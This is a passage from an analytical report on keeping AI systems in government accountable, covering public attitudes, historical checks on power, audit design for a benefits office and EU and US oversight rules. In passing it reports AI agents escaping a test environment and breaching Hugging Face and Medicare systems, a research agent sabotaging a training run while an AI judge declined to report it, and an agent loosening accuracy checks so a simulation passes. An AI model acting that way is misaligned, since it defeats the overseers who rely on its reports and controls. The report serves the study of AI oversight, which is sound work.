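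Respondents in an earlier study gave more weight to results. Horvath and colleagues (2023) asked 2,143 people in Britain to choose between systems for issuing visas and parking permits. More human involvement made a system more acceptable, but cost and accuracy mattered more, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. People may care less about procedure when the decision affects someone else, as with visas, or when little is at stake, as with parking permits.

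In another experiment, about 9,000 Americans compared human and algorithmic decision-makers for bank loans and pretrial release. Bansak and Paulson, in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, found that respondents on average preferred humans even when performance was equal. Much of this preference came from people who believed that humans perform better in real life. Those people might change their minds if they saw an algorithm do well for several years, but someone who thinks machines shouldn't sentence people probably wouldn't.

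Unlike these experiments, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how people react to a government becoming dependent on AI. About 1,200 people in Britain read short descriptions of how officials or AI handle taxes, welfare and bail. Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also made people feel they were losing control. Among those who also read a paragraph about the state becoming dependent on AI, 82% felt a loss of control, compared with 45% of those who read about human officials. Their trust in government was also lower than that of people who read about human officials.

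Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", since early benefits can hide a later loss of control. No participants read a similar warning about human officials, so part of the effect may come from reading any bad news about government. But the experiment suggests that people mind dependence when someone points it out. An official who wants to introduce a popular AI system has little reason to include such a warning alongside the benefits.

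### Why voters might choose fewer checks

Voters sometimes remove checks knowingly. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013), the economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik explain how this can be sensible. In their model, checks stop a president from taking public money, but they also make the president cheaper to bribe, because someone who earns little from office values a bribe more.

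Suppose a president's satisfaction from money is the square root of the amount in millions of dollars, and betraying the voters would lower his satisfaction by 2 units. With checks, he makes nothing from office, so a bribe of $4 million is enough. Without checks, he takes $4 million of public money, which gives him 2 units. He would then need 4 units, or $16 million in total, to betray the voters, so the bribe has to be $12 million. If a policy would move $10 million from the rich to the poor, the rich would pay $4 million to stop it but not $12 million.

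Without checks, the poor gain $10 million but lose $4 million to the president, leaving them with $6 million. With checks, they get the full $10 million unless the rich bribe him, in which case they get nothing. If the chance of a successful bribe is above 40%, the poor do better on average without checks. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik point to Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia, where majorities voted between 1999 and 2009 for new constitutions that strengthened the president. Those constitutions also contained many popular social rights, so the votes don't show how people felt about the checks alone.

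The model assumes that voters fear somebody else controls their politicians, but it doesn't require a president with a good record. Rama's promise of corruption-free tenders appealed to the same fear. An AI system has no use for a bribe, so it may look like a way to avoid capture without the drawbacks of an unchecked president. But as with Diella, the people who control its instructions could still take bribes.

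### Safety and term limits in El Salvador

El Salvador had more than 6,600 killings in 2015, over 100 per 100,000 people. In 2024 the official count was 114, or about 1.9 per 100,000. Nayib Bukele, president since 2019, won re-election in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to let presidents run for re-election as often as they like and to lengthen their terms from five years to six.

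Many Salvadorans who had lived under gangs were grateful for the safety, and some would have given up a lot for it. They also had little reason to defend the older parties, whose former presidents faced serious corruption charges. But Bukele gained control of the courts before most of his success against the gangs. In May 2021, his party's new majority dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the constitutional court. The replacement judges ruled that September that he could run again, despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election.

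By then, killings had fallen to about 18 per 100,000 people, half the 2019 rate. The emergency powers that most people associate with the fall came later, in March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days. Police could arrest people without a warrant, and they arrested more than 80,000 over the next three years.

Bukele's good record helped him win elections, and control of the legislature and courts removed obstacles that an election alone wouldn't have. Voters never voted on term limits in a referendum. Under the old rules, one legislature had to approve a constitutional amendment and the next had to ratify it, which gave voters an election in between. The legislature abolished the requirement for a second vote by the next legislature in January 2025.

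Bukele's record is also harder to judge than it looks. Killings had been falling since 2015, before he took office. In 2021 the US Treasury accused his government of secretly giving gangs benefits in return for fewer killings. The official count leaves out people killed by the police, and human rights groups have documented hundreds of deaths in custody. Polls show very high approval, but some people may be afraid to criticise a government that can easily arrest them. The independent judges and prosecutors who could have investigated these questions were among the first people Bukele's party removed.

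### The backlash against AI in 2026

In 2026 AI became much more capable, and governments and voters scrutinised it more. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The withdrawal is direct evidence that a government can still take a leading AI system out of use, but weaker evidence about systems that people have relied on for years. The most advanced models are usually the newest, so few hospitals or ministries would have built their work around these two models, and the withdrawal lasted only 19 days. The government's own checks are also hard for outsiders to verify. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials wouldn't disclose how their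 new arrangements for testing models work.

Also in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government is planning new rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This resembles the way scandals led to reform in medicine. But Australians were reacting to unauthorized access, so their reaction is weak evidence of whether they would keep checking a system that did its job well.

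Governments can tighten control of new AI models while people supervise everyday AI work less closely. Programmers with more experience of Claude Code let it act without approval more often, and a government can restrict the next model while its own staff stop reading what the current one produces. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but nervousness is growing. Rama came closer than either government to refusing AI authority when he decided in November to keep people in charge of public tenders, though the system had not yet awarded any contracts.

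On 3 November, American voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

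Some of those voters may also have wanted to slow AI down, and a data centre was the only part of AI on their ballot. But someone can vote against a data centre and still take a chatbot's advice about a rash. If the companies paid for the extra electricity and cleaned up the air, much of the opposition might disappear, whatever the AI systems inside were used to decide.

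## Which safeguards worked and whether they fit AI

The arrangements that kept central bankers, doctors and officials answerable were more specific than the power to stop a data centre, which doesn't let anyone check or reverse an AI system's decisions. Nine of these arrangements came up often enough to compare.

One of the nine, the right of appeal, failed under Robodebt, an automated debt-collection scheme that Australia's government ran from 2015 to 2019. The scheme assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for many people with irregular work, and it pursued more than 400,000 people. Some of them appealed to a tribunal and won. The government applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed and kept the scheme running until a case reached a federal court. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but an AI system could also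 keep repeating the same mistake.

In the table, strong evidence means a randomised experiment, moderate means experience across many cases, and weak means a few histories or a comparison with obvious gaps.

| Safeguard | Case that supports it | Strength of evidence | Known failure | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Ministers set the Bank of England's inflation target and the Bank sets interest rates | Moderate, but the effect is hard to isolate | One added sentence let Moses's authority borrow for almost any purpose | The system decides claims but can't change the criteria or take on new kinds of decision |
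| Measurement by someone else | The B-04 trial found no significant advantage for the radical mastectomy | Strong | Managers at Mid Staffordshire blamed a high death rate on clerical coding | Auditors work from original files and later outcomes |
| Published reasons | The Bank of England publishes votes and explains missed targets | Weak | With inflation nine points over target, the rule only required more letters | Each decision names the rule and facts behind it |
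| Fixed term with renewal | Congress had to vote publicly to keep Robert Mueller at the FBI | Weak | The FBI's campaign against King lasted less than five years | Authority ends on a set date unless the board renews it after new tests |
| Random inspection | Injuries fell by 9.4% at randomly inspected workplaces in California | Strong, but only for dangerous industries | Final checks on every 737 MAX missed bolts that were hidden from view | Auditors review a random sample, plus every high-stakes decision |
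| Right of appeal | Job seekers valued it about equally at high and low error rates | Strong that people want it, weak that it improves decisions | Robodebt | A person decides again before seeing the system's answer |
| No independent income | Toll money helped keep Moses in power | Weak | Budgets can become a means of political pressure, so the Fed funds itself | The system controls no money or computing power beyond its task |
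| Retained human skill | Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI after they had begun using it | Weak | Experts who practise still become complacent | Staff decide some claims unaided all year |
| Usable power to withdraw | Governor Rockefeller accepted Moses's resignation | Weak | Turkey's president removed three central bank governors, and inflation reached 85% | Staff or an older system can take over, and a yearly drill tests this |

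A safeguard may work even if the evidence for it is weak. Researchers can't randomly assign officials like Robert Moses to cities, so evidence about fixed terms and independent income will probably always come from a few careers.

The failures suggest that these safeguards depend on one another. People could appeal against Robodebt, and an outside company measured Mid Staffordshire's death rate, but nobody had to act on what the appeals or the measurements revealed. An AI system with eight of the nine safeguards could still escape control if nobody had the power to withdraw it.

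A mandate also has to be changeable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One way to lose it is to become unable to reset the goals. Suppose a legislature changes who qualifies for a benefit, but the office that administers it takes a year to get its AI system to apply the new rule. Every audit that year might show that the system followed its old mandate perfectly. The office could test for this delay in advance by changing a rule in a copy of the system and timing how long the change takes to work.

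### Nothing to lose

Some of these safeguards work partly because people worry about the consequences for themselves. A central bank governor wants to avoid writing an embarrassing letter to the Chancellor, and a doctor doesn't want to lose a licence. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an AI system has no career, professional standing or liberty to protect. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but the penalties for a bad decision fall on the people and organisations around it, so they don't deter the system at the moment it acts.

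DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening an accuracy check or dropping a diagnostic, but either change might hide a real problem. A scientist who knowingly did that would be risking their reputation. The agent might be able to predict the damage just as well, but it wouldn't bear the consequences.

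This weakens published reasons and fixed terms, which lose any force they had as threats. But reasons still give an auditor something to check, and an expiry date still forces a board to make a decision it might otherwise put off. Narrow mandates, outside measurement and the power to withdraw hardly depend on fear.

DeBardeleben doubts that giving AI systems something to lose would help, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. In Sobel's model, an enemy with trust to lose behaves perfectly only until the stakes are high enough, which is another reason for doubt.

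### Speed, sameness and opacity

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person more than seven working weeks.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. A legislature that reviews an AI system twice a year, as it might question a central banker, can still change the system's mandate, but it can't step in on the afternoon something goes wrong. The office that runs the system therefore needs limits that take effect without a meeting. For instance, it could set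 a benefits system to stop automatically if it refuses twice as many claims as usual in one day.

An AI system's mistakes can also spread further than an official's. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule about carers harms the carers on one caseload, while an AI system that misunderstands it may harm every carer in the country. But mistakes are easier to find when one system makes every decision. If 100 caseworkers decide the claims, an audit of 3,000 claims covers 30 decisions by each of them. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 30 decisions shows only that a caseworker's error rate is probably below 10%. If one system decides all the claims, finding no errors in the same audit shows that its error rate is probably below 0.1%.

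Similarity is a bigger problem when AI systems check each other. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by Anthropic in which an AI research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge reviewed the record and didn't report the sabotage because it had the same objection. DeBardeleben recommends that reviewers have a different task, different information or a different design from the system they review, but accepts that models trained on similar data with similar methods will still share many faults. A model from another company is therefore a better reviewer than a second copy of the same model, but it isn't fully independent.

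AI systems are also opaque. Officials may lie or forget, but they can answer follow-up questions under oath, and other people usually have some idea of how they think. A language model can write a fluent explanation that doesn't describe what produced its decision. The office could partly get around this by running 10,000 old claims through a copy of the system, changing only the claimants' surnames. If more decisions change than when it runs the identical claims twice, surnames are affecting the results, regardless of the model's explanations. A caseworker couldn't be tested this way because they might remember the first decision.

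This kind of testing is an advantage AI systems have over human officials, and so is logging. Hoover kept his most sensitive papers in a private office, whereas an organization can record everything an AI system reads and does. The log has to be kept where neither the system nor its supplier can alter it. Replacing a system is also easier than removing a Fed governor, since nobody has to prove misconduct. But a replacement starts without a track record, and so does a major update to the old system, because the earlier version made the 3,000 clean decisions.

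### Who has to answer

An AI system has nothing to lose, so someone else has to answer for its decisions. The usual candidates are the developer, which built the system, and the deployer, which put it to use.

DeBardeleben thinks it was a mistake to say that the model in the Hugging Face break-in "went rogue". OpenAI had told the model to pursue advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer. A benefits office that buys a system has a harder problem, because only the supplier understands the model and only the office knows the claimants, so each can plausibly blame the other.

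The most sensible approach is to hold each party responsible for what it can control. The head of the office should answer for how much authority the system has and whether anyone checks it. The supplier should answer for known faults and undisclosed changes. Congress imposed a similar duty on aircraft makers after the 737 MAX crashes.

DeBardeleben considers the objection that holding companies liable is already enough, as societies do for autopilots and medical devices without trying to punish the devices. He partly agrees. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and something has to stop a bad decision first. Liability prevents harm only if it leads the deployer to install checks in advance, and a deployer who has seen nothing go wrong for years may not expect a lawsuit.

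### An audit of 200,000 benefit claims

Suppose an AI system decides 200,000 benefit claims a year. At the end of each day, the office randomly chooses some of that day's claims for experienced staff to review, 3,000 a year in total. If the system is wrong on 0.1% of claims, it makes 200 mistakes a year, and the year's reviews have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Now suppose the system makes mistakes only on the 500 claims with the highest stakes, such as those from people who are terminally ill, and gets 10 of them (2%) wrong. The audit covers 1.5% of all claims, so it has only about one chance in seven of including any of the 10. If the staff reviewed all 500, they could find every mistake.

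The office could do this without a bigger audit by reviewing all 500 high-stakes claims and 2,500 of the others. The chance of catching a widespread 0.1% error would fall from 95% to 92%. The office should use its own records to decide which claims are high-stakes, because a system that labelled them itself could leave out high-stakes claims it had misunderstood.

These figures are correct only if reviewers notice every mistake they see. If tests with planted errors showed that reviewers notice only 60% of mistakes, they would find about six of the ten high-stakes mistakes, and the chance of catching the widespread error would fall to 78%.

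Auditing every day also limits how far an error can spread. If staff review one claim in 80 and notice every mistake in the claims they review, the first mistake they catch will be, on average, the system's 80th. Reaching that point takes about three days if the system gets 5% of claims wrong, and nearly five months if it gets 0.1% wrong. An office that audited only in December would let through a year of mistakes at either error rate.

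Appeals will reveal other mistakes to the office, but mostly ones that hurt claimants, because hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much. The office should record and publish what share of appeals succeed and why. If most successful appeals involve the same rule, it should reopen every case that used the rule, including those of people who never appealed. Australia's government could have done this in the early years of Robodebt.

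The audit shows whether the system makes mistakes, but not whether the office could manage without it. To test that, the office needs a yearly drill in which staff decide claims without the system. Suppose the office receives 200,000 claims a year and each caseworker can decide 2,000. It needed 100 caseworkers before it bought the system and has kept 25. They could handle about a quarter of the claims, so after a four-week failure about 11,500 people would be waiting for a decision.

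That may be acceptable if the staff can identify the people who will run out of food. The drill would show whether they can, how many decisions they get right, and whether anyone still knows where the old forms are. A copy of the system could privately decide the same claims during the drill, so the office could compare the system directly with its staff.

One week a year isn't enough practice to keep a skill. The audit would take less than two people's time, so the 25 caseworkers could handle appeals and still spend most of the year deciding randomly chosen claims without the system's help. This is expensive, because the system would replace 75 caseworkers instead of nearly 100. But it would keep the caseworkers skilled, provide decisions to compare with the system's, and make it practical to withdraw the system.

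### What current rules supply

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Where the law allows such decisions, people often have a right to appeal by asking for human intervention and contesting the result. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators require the human reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and to know enough to weigh the relevant data, so a token review isn't enough.

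In 2023 the EU's highest court went further, ruling that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court considered what had real authority over the decision, not just who signed the letter. But a claimant can't easily find out whether the caseworker who signed a refusal read the file or spent four seconds on it.

The EU's AI Act covers oversight in more detail. In the official text published by the European Commission, *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them safely. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Systems used to decide whether someone qualifies for public benefits count as high-risk.

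These articles give people the power to override the system and, on paper, ensure that they have some skill. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on developers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets per hour. The World Economic Forum article adds that a law can guarantee that people are able to step in, but not that they will know when to. It proposes requiring overseers to show that they can override the system and to practise working without it, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot.

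The oversight rules for high-risk systems haven't taken effect yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems covered by the Act's Annex I, which deals with regulated products such as medical devices.

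Public authorities have even longer to comply for systems they already use. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives them until 2 August 2030, unless the system's design changes significantly first. A benefits office that introduced an AI system in October 2027 could use it for nearly three years before Article 14 applied. By then, the office might have no caseworkers left who had done the job themselves.

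The United States has concentrated on the most capable models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The executive order lets developers submit models before release but explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence. But ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only.

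This arrangement provides outside measurement and a power to withdraw that the government has used, but not published reasons. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, worries that a president could hold back one company's model to help a rival. It wants mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president. Britain's rules for overriding its central bank, which give Parliament the final say, show that such a legislative check is possible. Testing a model for hacking ability also wouldn't reveal whether a hospital has stopped checking the model's bed allocations.

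Six technology companies agreed to outside evaluation in an accord with the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent board members receives all their reports. The design is reasonable, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Doctors had a similar arrangement for most of the twentieth century, but theirs was backed by a licensing law.

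Amodei had argued for using outsiders earlier that month. He wrote that Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposed evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has begun working with some. Like Ben Bernanke at the Bank of England, they could provide much better measurements than a published report does. Their value depends on whether they can publish findings that the company dislikes, and on who can end their contract.

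In November 2026 Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at improving later ones, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei said the wait may get longer.

The two-week wait doesn't match any of the nine safeguards, though it allows time for outside measurement. Because Anthropic can run many copies of a model at once, two weeks is long enough for an enormous number of tests, but too short to see how people's habits change once they rely on the model. The wait also ends on a set date whatever the tests find, unless the company decides to extend it. It would be more like a fixed term with renewal if an outside evaluator had to agree before the model could start work.

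None of these rules makes an AI system's authority expire unless somebody renews it. They also don't stop a system from building up money, computing power or exclusive records, as Moses built up tolls and finished drawings, and none clearly requires random audits of ordinary decisions or staff who regularly do the work without AI. A careful deployer could adopt all four safeguards without waiting for a law, but it would have to pay for them.

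### Whether competition punishes checks

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose to firms without it, and the US government has had a similar worry about competition between countries. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a May 2026 signing event for an earlier version of his executive order because he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Amodei considers a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

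The burden of a check depends heavily on its design. Requiring a person to approve every action could ruin a company whose rivals' systems act in seconds. An audit happens after the decision, so it doesn't cause delay, and in the benefits office, which used to have 100 caseworkers, audits take the time of 1.5. A narrow mandate, complete logs and an expiry date also add fairly little burden. Competition should therefore weaken random audits the least, and the evidence for them is among the strongest.

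The randomised study of California workplaces offers some evidence that businesses can survive inspection. It found no effect on sales or firms' survival, though it could have missed a small one. Boeing's history partly supports both sides. Competition gave the company a reason to keep its regulator poorly informed, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but the crashes then cost Boeing far more than simulator training would have cost its customers. However, the market punished Boeing only after people had died, and it might never have punished a company whose mistakes were harder to see.

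Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". When people choose Anthropic over another employer because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well happen, but the evidence is his account of his own company. Pressure from hiring also works best for practices that job candidates can see. It is unlikely to help when, for example, a customer's benefits office stops holding drills, because few engineers will turn down a job over that.

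A law that applies to every competitor is more reliable. American drug makers can't sell a new drug without expensive trials showing that it works, so no company gains by skipping them. Amodei wants Congress to pass a similar law for AI that would require risk assessments and audits and limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors. He opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A national law can't solve that problem, so he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

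Competition between countries is a better argument against slowing the development of new AI models than against checking how an office uses one. Auditing 3,000 claims at an American benefits office won't cause the United States to fall behind China. Many of the bodies with the most power over people, such as courts, tax offices and benefits agencies, have no direct competitors, so people can't go elsewhere for a faster decision.

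Such bodies do have budgets, though, and the 25 caseworkers who can still do the job unaided would be the easiest to cut. They cost far more than the audit, and their main benefit comes in a year when something goes wrong. If legislators want the office to keep them, they will probably have to set the number in law and fund the posts separately, so that cutting them doesn't free up money for anything else.
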